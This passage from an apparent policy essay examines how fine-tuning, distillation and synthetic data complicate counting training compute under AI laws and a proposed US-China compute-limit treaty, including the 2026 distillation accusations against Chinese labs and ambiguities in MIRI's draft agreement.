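| Add later training only if it exceeds 15% of the original | 37.5%, so it counts: over | 10.5%, so it does not count: under |

The first model is the simpler case because both rules that consider later training put it over the limit. A government that denied a violation would have to insist that the runs were separate. The treaty's text might support that argument, as the text of Executive Order 14110 arguably did, but the argument would fit poorly with a treaty meant to limit powerful models. The second model is more dangerous for the treaty because each side could rely on a rule that serious people have proposed. One government would consider the model 5 per cent over the limit, while the other would consider it ordinary fine-tuning of a lawful model.

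Measurement error would make both cases worse. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. If a treaty adopted the same margin, a developer that honestly estimated its total at 9 × 10²⁵ might have used anything up to 1.17 × 10²⁶, a range that includes both models' totals. Reagan's staff similarly objected to limits on lasers because American intelligence could not have measured their power to better than a factor of two.

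Whether a law counts all added compute or exempts small additions matters only for models already near the limit. A 15 per cent addition can take a model over 10²⁶ operations only if the base model already used more than about 8.7 × 10²⁵. A drafter could therefore count every stage but require detailed records only for models close to the limit, so the people who make tens of thousands of small modifications would not need to keep them.

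Counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold would burden developers just below it. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it undesirable to count the fine-tuning that aligns a model with human preferences. Developers that cross a threshold in the laws now in force face more paperwork and oversight. But if a treaty set a hard cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that had used 9.9 × 10²⁵ to pretrain a model would have only 10²⁴ left for making it safer. The drafter could exempt safety training, but inspectors would then have to judge what the training was for.

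## Distillation and synthetic data: whose computation counts

Computation is harder to count for distillation than for continued training of a single model, where all the disputed computation went into that model's parameters. Much of the computation behind a student model's abilities went into its teacher, which may belong to a different company in a different country. The total for a single student could vary by a factor of thousands, depending on how much of the teacher's computation a treaty included.

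### Where distillation becomes synthetic data

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a typical distillation project. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported the case in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

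A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the teacher's predictions for existing, possibly human-written text instead of having the teacher generate new text. The teacher performs about the same amount of computation per token either way, but a rule that counted only "synthetic data generation" might not count this computation because it produces no new text.

Synthetic data is the wider category, and whether a particular data set counts as distillation depends on how the two models compare and what the developer was trying to do. Several common practices could carry either name:

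- A model rewrites a textbook that a person wrote, to make it clearer.
- A developer's last model writes practice problems for a successor of the same size.
- A strong model grades answers that the student wrote itself.

Definitions of distillation differ on whether the teacher must be a larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos accept either one larger model or several small ones, while New York's legislature once wrote a definition that required a larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a closely related method called kickstarting, in which the student learns from a teacher's demonstrations but may later surpass it.

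Reinforcement learning makes the boundary even less clear, because it combines generation with training. If the model trains on every attempt, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25 per cent. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 20 of every 26, or 77 per cent. A law that counted reinforcement learning in full but ignored synthetic data would give developers a reason to stop the process after each batch, save the good attempts to a file and call the next step fine-tuning.

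### One student, three totals

Suppose a developer trained a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the teacher uses 2 × 10¹¹ parameters for each token. It writes 10¹² tokens of text, which takes

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

A student with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters then trains on all of that text once, which takes

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

| What the rule counts | Total for the student | Under a limit of 10²⁶ |
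|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.12% of the limit |
| That, plus generating its data | 5.2 × 10²³ | 0.52% of the limit |
| Both, plus training the teacher | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Five times the limit |

The largest total is roughly 4,000 times the smallest, even though everyone agrees on what the engineers did. Disputes over fine-tuning usually concern additions of only a few tens of per cent.

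A major advantage of counting only the student's training is that an inspector can check it from the records of the chips used. This rule also treats machine-written text like human-written text, and nobody proposes counting the effort that went into writing an encyclopedia. But it would allow a government to use a very large teacher that predated the treaty, or that belonged to a country outside it, to train any number of capable students, each using about a thousandth of the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a domestic version, in which a company trains an "incognito" teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold.

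Counting the computation used to generate the data would include work that somebody did specifically for this student, and it would remove the incentive to relabel reinforcement learning. But the total would then depend on facts that nobody could learn by examining the student. Two developers could train identical students on identical files and get different totals because models of different sizes had written the files. Discarded text would also add to the total. If the developer in the example kept only one token in a hundred, the teacher would have to write 10¹⁴ tokens to supply the same amount of training data. That would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 300 times as much as training the student. A developer that buys its answers from another company usually cannot calculate the total, because the leading companies rarely publish how many parameters their models use.

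The argument for adding the teacher's training is that the student's abilities came from it. A treaty meant to limit powerful models would defeat its purpose if it ignored the source of their power. But the rule has no natural stopping point. If each of the 10,750 examples from Shanghai ran to 1,000 tokens, training on them took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under this rule, the university would have had to add all the computation that produced o1, a figure OpenAI has not published. Recent web text includes some written by AI models, so nearly every new model would also have to add the total of the largest model whose output had reached the web. A hundred students of the teacher in the example would together count for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once.

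A drafter could count a share of the teacher's training compute toward each student's total. If the teacher generated 10¹⁵ tokens over its working life, the student's share for its 10¹² tokens would be a thousandth, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would bring its total to about 10²⁴, a more sensible figure. But nobody would know the final share until the owner retired the teacher, and a student's total would keep falling as other customers used the teacher more.

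Pistillo and Villalobos propose two simpler rules. One would cover any student whose teacher is over the threshold, whatever the student's own total. The other would lower the threshold about tenfold for models made by distillation, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the European Union. The first rule would cover the student in the example, but the second would not, because the student's total is below both lowered thresholds even when it includes the compute used to generate its data. Both rules would also need a minimum amount of distilled data, or a handful of the teacher's answers would be enough to trigger them.

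### How much computation distillation saves

The tenfold figure is a rough summary of older and very different results. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. They also cite MiniMA, a small model that its developers distilled from one of Meta's Llama models with one-fiftieth of the computation. Several of their other examples compare model sizes, but a student a tenth the size of its teacher takes a tenth of the computation to train only if both are trained on the same number of tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the experiments behind such figures to measure savings in computation.

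Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more direct comparison. Alibaba's engineers trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, one by reinforcement learning and one by distillation from a larger Qwen model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and distillation took 1,800. The distilled version solved about 74 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 68 per cent for the other version. This tenfold reduction applies only to one late stage of training, and it leaves out the computation used for the larger model.

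That omission matters a great deal. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a teacher and a student. It found that, up to a certain amount of computation, distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a developer would have to train a teacher for only one student, it generally does better to train the student directly.

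Whether distillation saves computation therefore depends, like the legal count, on how much of the teacher's training one counts toward the student. It saves a lot if one counts none of that training and generally nothing if one counts all of it toward a single student. A government trying to get around a limit would benefit most from a teacher that someone else had already trained.

### What the EU and New York decided

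The EU's AI Act comes closest to the middle count. Because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, a provider in the example would count 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines make an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider that downloads such data would seldom know how much compute went into producing it.

Pistillo and Villalobos go too far in writing that the Act does not address distillation. When a teacher generates text for a student to train on, it is generating synthetic data, which the recital lists, whatever the developer calls the project. They are right that the recital does not mention the teacher's own training. A lawyer who wanted to include that training could argue that the recital's list only gives examples. An opponent could reply that the recital covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and that a company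 usually trains a teacher to sell it, not to improve a later student.

The opponent's argument works for most commercial teacher models, but it would fail for a secret one that a company trained only to distil it. Whether the same computation counted could then depend on what the company had planned.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) took a different approach. The bill treated a model as a "frontier model" if a developer made it by distilling another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computation. It defined distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

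This avoided the arithmetic of counting the teacher's computation, since it was enough that the teacher had qualified. But almost every phrase left room for argument:

- A student as large as its teacher was outside the definition.
- So, on a literal reading, was a student that learned by reinforcement learning from a teacher's scores.
- The teacher had to qualify by its own training computation, so a student of a student escaped.
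- A company could argue that a student that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else did not have "similar" capabilities.

The $5 million floor was also high. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run, at average American cloud prices, so it excluded the cost of generating data. At the rate implied by DeepSeek's accounts for V3, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per $2 chip-hour, the student in the example would cost roughly $200,000 to train, about 1/25 of the floor.

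The bill placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. In practice, the distillation clause would mainly have stopped established companies from moving their best abilities into smaller models that the law did not cover.

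The clause never took effect because the New York State Legislature dropped it when amending the act. The new definition covers only the original training run and modifications that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A student model with its own parameters is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's computation presumably does not count. The new text also does not mention generating data.

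New York and California could still close the gap. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that New York's regulators can make their own rules, while California's technology department can recommend new definitions to the legislature. For now, the student in the example would be far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the two states' thresholds for frontier models, even though its teacher is well above them all.

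### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Distillation was a standard technique long before it became a diplomatic problem. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

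The developers gave more detail in February 2026. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to the policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries.

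Even the largest of these figures represents little computation. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the data in the worked example. A model the size of that teacher could generate them with 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign that Anthropic described would therefore add little to the total under a treaty that counted the computation used to generate data. If the campaign did serious harm, the reason must be the quality of the answers.

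The American government took up the complaint that spring. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The next day the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, 2026).

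In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important tests at a fraction of the cost. DW reports that President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese AI in response.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness" and hid what they were doing. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them, and bought access through a grey market of proxies known as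 "transfer stations". The agencies advised American companies to detect such customers and "subtly alter" the answers those customers receive.

Most of this concerns how the companies got the answers, and for good reason. Honest developers often distil other companies' models, so distillation alone is weak evidence that a developer cheated. A network of false accounts is much stronger evidence, because a customer with permission would not need one.

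The advisory's account of DeepSeek is less convincing. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek had released both, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the supposed distillation period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but if so, the list does not show what went into the originals.

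This affects a dispute about counting in the advisory itself. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that the company acquired by distillation. As in the worked example, the size of that cost depends almost entirely on whether it includes the teachers' training. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, which would add less than 2 per cent to DeepSeek's figure. If the cost includes what American companies spent to train the teachers, it could be many times DeepSeek's figure.

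### The Chinese replies

In July a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to have depended on distilling them. This argument is weak because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers is one of the faster stages of training. A short interval limits how much a developer can distil but does not rule out distillation.

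In private, Chinese officials apparently relied more on the defence. They had discussed distillation with American officials in Chengdu that same month. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. There is no published Chinese account of the exchange. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai publicly makes a similar argument, that American policymakers have politicised distillation and no longer treat it as a neutral technical practice.

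The charge of a double standard has some basis. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have been building products on Chinese open models. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters for others to use has usually given permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the parameters of their leading models, and their terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry's statement gives no examples of American companies breaking a Chinese developer's terms, which it would need to show a true double standard.

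### Breach of contract, law or treaty

Officials and journalists have described the same conduct as a breach of terms, a crime and theft, and each accusation needs different evidence.

| Accusation | What would have to be true | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The company accepted terms that forbid the use, or got round them | The American agencies allege this; the Chinese commerce ministry denies that there is any evidence of distillation |
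| Breach of law | A statute forbids the distillation itself or the way the company got access | Distillation in itself is not illegal; fraud or theft of trade secrets could be |
| Breach of an agreement between states | China promised the United States to prevent it | No such agreement exists |

The contractual accusation is the simplest. If the companies opened false accounts to train competing models, they were evading terms they knew about. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a laboratory that bought a finished data set from a dealer might have had no agreement with OpenAI.

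Reports of the advisory show how easily the accusation becomes stronger in retelling. CyberScoop wrote that the government was accusing Chinese companies of an effort to "illegally distill" American models, while Reuters said that distillation is not illegal. Both could be defensible, since a lawful technique can depend on unlawful access to a model. In Chengdu, the American officials were more careful, warning that some of the activity "could amount to" theft of intellectual property.

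An accusation against the Chinese state would be even harder to support. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is not responsible for a private company's act merely because it knew about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, and found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

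### How much of China's progress it explains

The United States cares about distillation partly because it restricts China's access to advanced chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. An American model answers a hard question once, on American chips, and a Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes. Other Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's models to write training material in foreign languages and to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming task.

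An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and had obvious reasons to prefer their own account. Reuters' documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how good the models would have been without it. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, as Alibaba did with an 8-billion-parameter student model and its own teacher model. No one has published such a test for a leading Chinese model.

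If the two countries had agreed to limit each model to 10²⁶ FLOP, this disagreement would have become a legal one. Suppose a Chinese company used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a student model, partly on answers from an American teacher model that had been trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement. China would count only the student's training and report a model well under the limit. If the United States believed that the student's abilities came mainly from the teacher, it could count the training of both models and announce a violation. But most of the computation it counted would have taken place in the United States, and China could not have checked the total because the American company had kept the teacher's figure secret.

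## Draft AI treaties and the disputes their wording invites

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but as of December 2026 no government has accepted a treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The only detailed wording for such a limit comes from researchers.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

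In September 2026 China and the United States added a dialogue on AI to their continuing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to hold another exchange and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

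The American text also refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to "AI". Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference is harmless in a promise to meet but could be serious in a treaty, because many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any person. A ban on superintelligence might then apply to all AI, including spellcheckers, or to no existing system.

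Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation", which is a much narrower rule.

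The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions a limit on training or a separate session of the dialogue. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

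The incident channel is just as vague. Public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel for urgent warnings would also be of limited use in an interpretation dispute, which needs lawyers and engineers who can meet regularly and compare readings, as American and Soviet officials did in the Standing Consultative Commission.

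### Where to put the limit

Proposals to ban large training runs set the limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the prices DeepSeek assumed for V3, a run at the lower limit would cost about $1.7 million and one at the higher limit about $1.7 billion. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford to reach the lower limit and would need to know exactly what counts toward it, while only the richest companies and governments could reach the higher one. The lower limit would prohibit a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which used about a three-hundredth of the compute the higher limit would allow.

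The most detailed draft uses the lowest figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. They cite an estimate that this amount has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in a little over six years produce what takes 10²⁷ today. Because of this trend, the draft also restricts research.

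### The MIRI draft

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law", and both versions call their numbers guesses. It would be unfair to treat either as a finished treaty, but a real negotiation would probably start from a text like this, and it is much better to find the ambiguities now.

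The main rules on training are the same in both versions:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run | Any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Post-training | Any training run after a model's pretraining |
| Limit on a training run | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Limit on a post-training run | 10²³ FLOP |
| Advance reporting | Required above 10²² FLOP |
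| Models older than the treaty | All further training counts as post-training |
| Number format | Count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual operations, whichever is higher |

The rule on older models avoids one of the hardest questions in the domestic laws, whether continued pretraining counts as a new run or as fine-tuning. The draft treats any further training of an old model as post-training, whatever data the developer uses. The continued training that turned DeepSeek's V3 base into V3.1 took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft would have banned it. V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require a report.

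The rule applies to an AI "created before" the treaty entered into force, but it is unclear whether that includes a model still in training on that date. Suppose a developer has used 6 × 10²³ FLOP by then and needs another 6 × 10²³ to finish. If the half-trained model already counts as created, the rest is post-training and far exceeds the post-training limit. If it does not, the whole run comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the training limit. But treaties do not normally apply to acts that took place before they entered into force, so the developer's government could count only the second half, which is well within the training limit.

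The number-format rule sets how to count operations done at different levels of precision. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without the rule a developer might argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half. The draft prevents this by using the higher of the two counts, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. More precise operations, such as 32-bit ones, count extra.

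The draft does not explain how to calculate the 16-bit equivalent. A 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations if the conversion is based on the number of bits, but if it is based on speed, the count depends on the chip. On Nvidia's H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 15 times slower than 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's specialised AI circuits.

It is also unclear whether to compare the two counts once for the whole run or separately for each type of operation. Suppose a run uses 3.8 × 10²³ operations in 8-bit and the same number in 32-bit, and that the conversion goes by bits:

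- For the whole run, the actual count is 7.6 × 10²³ and the 16-bit equivalent is 1.9 × 10²³ + 7.6 × 10²³ = 9.5 × 10²³. The higher figure is under the limit.
- For each type separately, the higher figures are 3.8 × 10²³ and 7.6 × 10²³, which add up to 1.14 × 10²⁴. That is over the limit.

Few developers would use such a mixture, and a technical annex could settle both points in a couple of sentences.

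The November 2025 paper changed who makes decisions much more than it changed the definitions:

| Question | Book version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | A new international agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Which techniques may such a run use? | No approved list | Only those on an approved list |
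| Who has the final say on changing the limits? | A council of 15 states, by majority | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who receives information about declared runs? | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation | A technical body, which shares it with the United States and China |

### Are successive runs added together?

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and then improves it in four further runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each run is below the limit that applies to it, but together they use 1.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

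The developer's government has a strong argument from the text. The draft prohibits "any training run" above the limit and defines post-training as a run after pretraining, which implies that the two are separate. Neither definition includes the word "cumulative", which settles this question in the EU's AI Act. The draft also allows post-training of old models that are already far above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit cannot apply to the total of all training a model has ever had.

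A rival would first cite the phrase "any computational process", which is broad enough to include a process with several stages. One of the draft's examples is curriculum training, in which a model moves through a planned series of lessons. The rival would also argue that a limit that restarts with each run defeats the treaty's purpose, because it does not limit the final model at all. Scher and colleagues describe their limit as one on "total training FLOP", but that phrase is in their summary, not in the treaty text.

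The permissive reading fits the treaty's wording better than the restrictive one but fits its purpose less well. The paper's approval rule would help in practice, because all five runs are above 10²² FLOP and an American or Chinese inspector could refuse to approve the last of them. But a refusal would stop the training without settling whether it was legal, and the developer's government could complain that the inspector had blocked something the treaty allowed. A better solution would be to count all the training that a model and its predecessors have received since the treaty entered into force.

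The paper's notes on the draft say the 10²³ limit "is meant to apply" to models older than the treaty, but the article covers "any post-training run". If a developer trained a new model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and post-trained it with 2 × 10²³, the article would prohibit the post-training, while the notes suggest it would be allowed. A single pretraining run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal, so a lawyer could call the ban unreasonable and use the notes to escape it, as Article 32 of the Vienna Convention might permit. If the drafters meant what they wrote in the notes, they could add "of a model created before this Agreement" to the article.

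### Does generating data count?

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model on text generated by another model, and generating that text took another 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model is legal if only its own training compute counts, but 20 per cent over the limit if the compute used to generate the text counts too.

A model does not optimise any parameters when it writes text, so on a plain reading the writing is not part of a training run. The drafters also included "data generation" in their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, so they evidently had it in mind and left it out of the definition of a training run. Supporters of the broad interpretation made the same kind of argument about the ABM Treaty's clauses on deployment.

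The best reply is that the definition expressly includes reinforcement learning and self-play, which both require the model to generate attempts first. If generation counts when the model trains on its attempts immediately, it seems arbitrary to exclude it when the developer saves them and trains on them the next day. This is a good reason to change the rule but a weaker argument about what the current wording means. The definition does not cover the computation used to train the teacher, which can be thousands of times larger than the student's.

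The paper offers another way to deal with distillation, because it requires developers to give inspectors all the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and to use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off the list, or allow it only from approved teachers, without deciding how much of the teacher's computation to count. This might be the most practical solution, though the body would have to decide which common engineering practices to forbid instead.

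### What about gains that leave the parameters unchanged?

A developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, giving it better tools or having many copies work together. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they are not training runs under the draft. The definition of frontier methods also explicitly excludes "prompting" and anything else that doesn't change a trained model's parameters.

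A government could object under Article I, which bans developing superintelligence "by any means" and activities that "materially advance" toward it. But the article adds "as described in this Agreement", which refers back to the specific limits on training, chips and research. The objection would be stronger if the technical body had already used its power to elaborate the list of dangerous activities.

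Scher and colleagues focus their framework on training because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures", but they acknowledge that new ways of using inference could undermine it. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right that heavy use of inference can replace about 99 per cent of a model's training computation, a lawful model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could sometimes match an ordinary one trained with 10²⁶.

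The draft defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network". This clearly includes adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that a developer trains and attaches to a model without altering the original ones. Learned prompts are harder to classify. A learned prompt is a list of numbers that a developer optimises and gives to the model in place of written instructions, so it could count as parameters under this definition or as "prompting" under the other one. Both techniques usually need little computation, so this uncertainty is less dangerous than the uncertainty about inference.

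### Where does permitted research end?

The draft restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It also allows training runs below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval". A laboratory could use a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to test a new algorithm that might make all future training cheaper, and the parties could then dispute whether the research restriction applies to a run below the threshold.

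The laboratory's government could argue that the article on training specifically allows the experiment. A rival could answer that this article does no more than exempt small runs from oversight, and that the restrictions on research still apply. American lawyers had a similar argument about whether the ABM Treaty's general ban on space-based systems or its special statement on new technology governed lasers in orbit.

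Scher and colleagues also leave open whether the researcher's aim or the effect of the work should decide, because they use both tests. In one place they want to stop the narrow set of research "aimed at" superintelligence, and in another, research that "advances toward" it. A hospital team that finds a better way to clean medical records for training could easily meet the second description without meeting the first.

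The approved list largely solves this for runs above 10²² FLOP. A new technique is not on the list, so a developer may not use it in such a run, whatever its inventor's purpose. Inspectors who found one would treat it as evidence of restricted research. The question remains open below 10²² FLOP. The drafters chose that figure partly because 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach it, so hobbyists would be unlikely to do so by accident.

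The ABM negotiators had a more natural boundary in field testing, which satellites could see. An AI experiment can take place entirely indoors. It uses the same operations as a large training run, only fewer of them, so any boundary between the two has to be a convention.

### Longer definitions or a statement of purpose

A longer definition would settle the cases it lists, but it would make an unlisted case look more clearly legal. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to invent a kind of AI that technically falls outside the definition.

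A purpose clause can cover methods that nobody foresaw, but each government then has to judge whether a method defeats the treaty's purpose. That would be difficult here because experts disagree about what leads to superintelligence. A sceptical government could sincerely believe that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP posed no risk of destroying humanity.

The MIRI draft avoids this argument with a legal presumption. If a developer trains above the limits without authorisation, the other parties "shall" assume that the developer aims to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The presumption makes sense for a secret project because inspectors could never prove what its leaders wanted.

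The presumption would be dangerous in an interpretation dispute. The government in the first example openly trained a model in five stages and counted each one separately, yet under the treaty it would be presumed to be pursuing human extinction. The other parties could then consider "Protective Actions", which might include disabling the data centre's chips. A drafter could limit the presumption to training that a government had failed to declare, so that an open disagreement about counting would go to the dispute procedure first.

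Worked examples in an annex would also help. The annex could list twenty imaginary models with their training histories and state whether each was legal. Negotiators who read the text differently would discover this when they reached the relevant example, and later governments would find it harder to claim that the text was unclear. But the examples would have to agree with the rules. They would also become outdated as methods changed, and negotiators under pressure might drop the ones they could not agree on.

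### Testing what a model can do

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a finished model can confirm that it is dangerous, but only after it is too late to prevent its creation.

Test results are also open to interpretation. A model may fail a task when testers give it a minute and succeed when they give it a day and better tools. Two governments could test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions because one put more effort into the testing. The treaty would need to specify the tasks, time, tools and passing score, but developers could then train their models with that test in mind.

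The draft gives tests a supporting role. The technical body may pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". "Worrisome" is very vague for a legal term. That vagueness may be acceptable for a short pause, which does not accuse anyone of a violation, but not for a finding that a government has broken the treaty.

### Declaring a run before it starts

Declaration in advance seems the most useful of these remedies, because a finished training run is so hard to reverse. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would reach it in just over a day and the limit on post-training in less than three hours, so the model would already exist if a commission met a month later.

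If a developer must describe its plans before training begins, the two governments can discover that they count differently while there is still nothing to condemn. The declaration is also evidence of good faith. A government that has disclosed its code, data and calculation of the total is unlikely to be hiding a breach, though it may still be testing how much its rival will tolerate.

A government declares only what it considers a training run, so if it believes that generating data does not count, it will not mention the data. The draft could avoid this problem by requiring governments to declare every large use of AI chips, whatever they call it, and leaving the legal classification for later. It already requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which provides a basis for such a rule.

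Developers would object to showing their code and data to a rival's inspectors, and the paper acknowledges the risk of leaks. The approval rule also lets either inspector refuse a run or demand changes, so the United States and China could each hold up the other's training runs even when they were plainly legal. A drafter could give an inspector who objects a fixed number of days to name the rule that the planned run would break.

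### A body that can revise the terms

The draft lets a technical body propose changes to the definitions, because negotiators cannot foresee how developers will train models in ten years. The body's head, the Director-General, can also change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change expires after thirty days unless the states on the council approve it.

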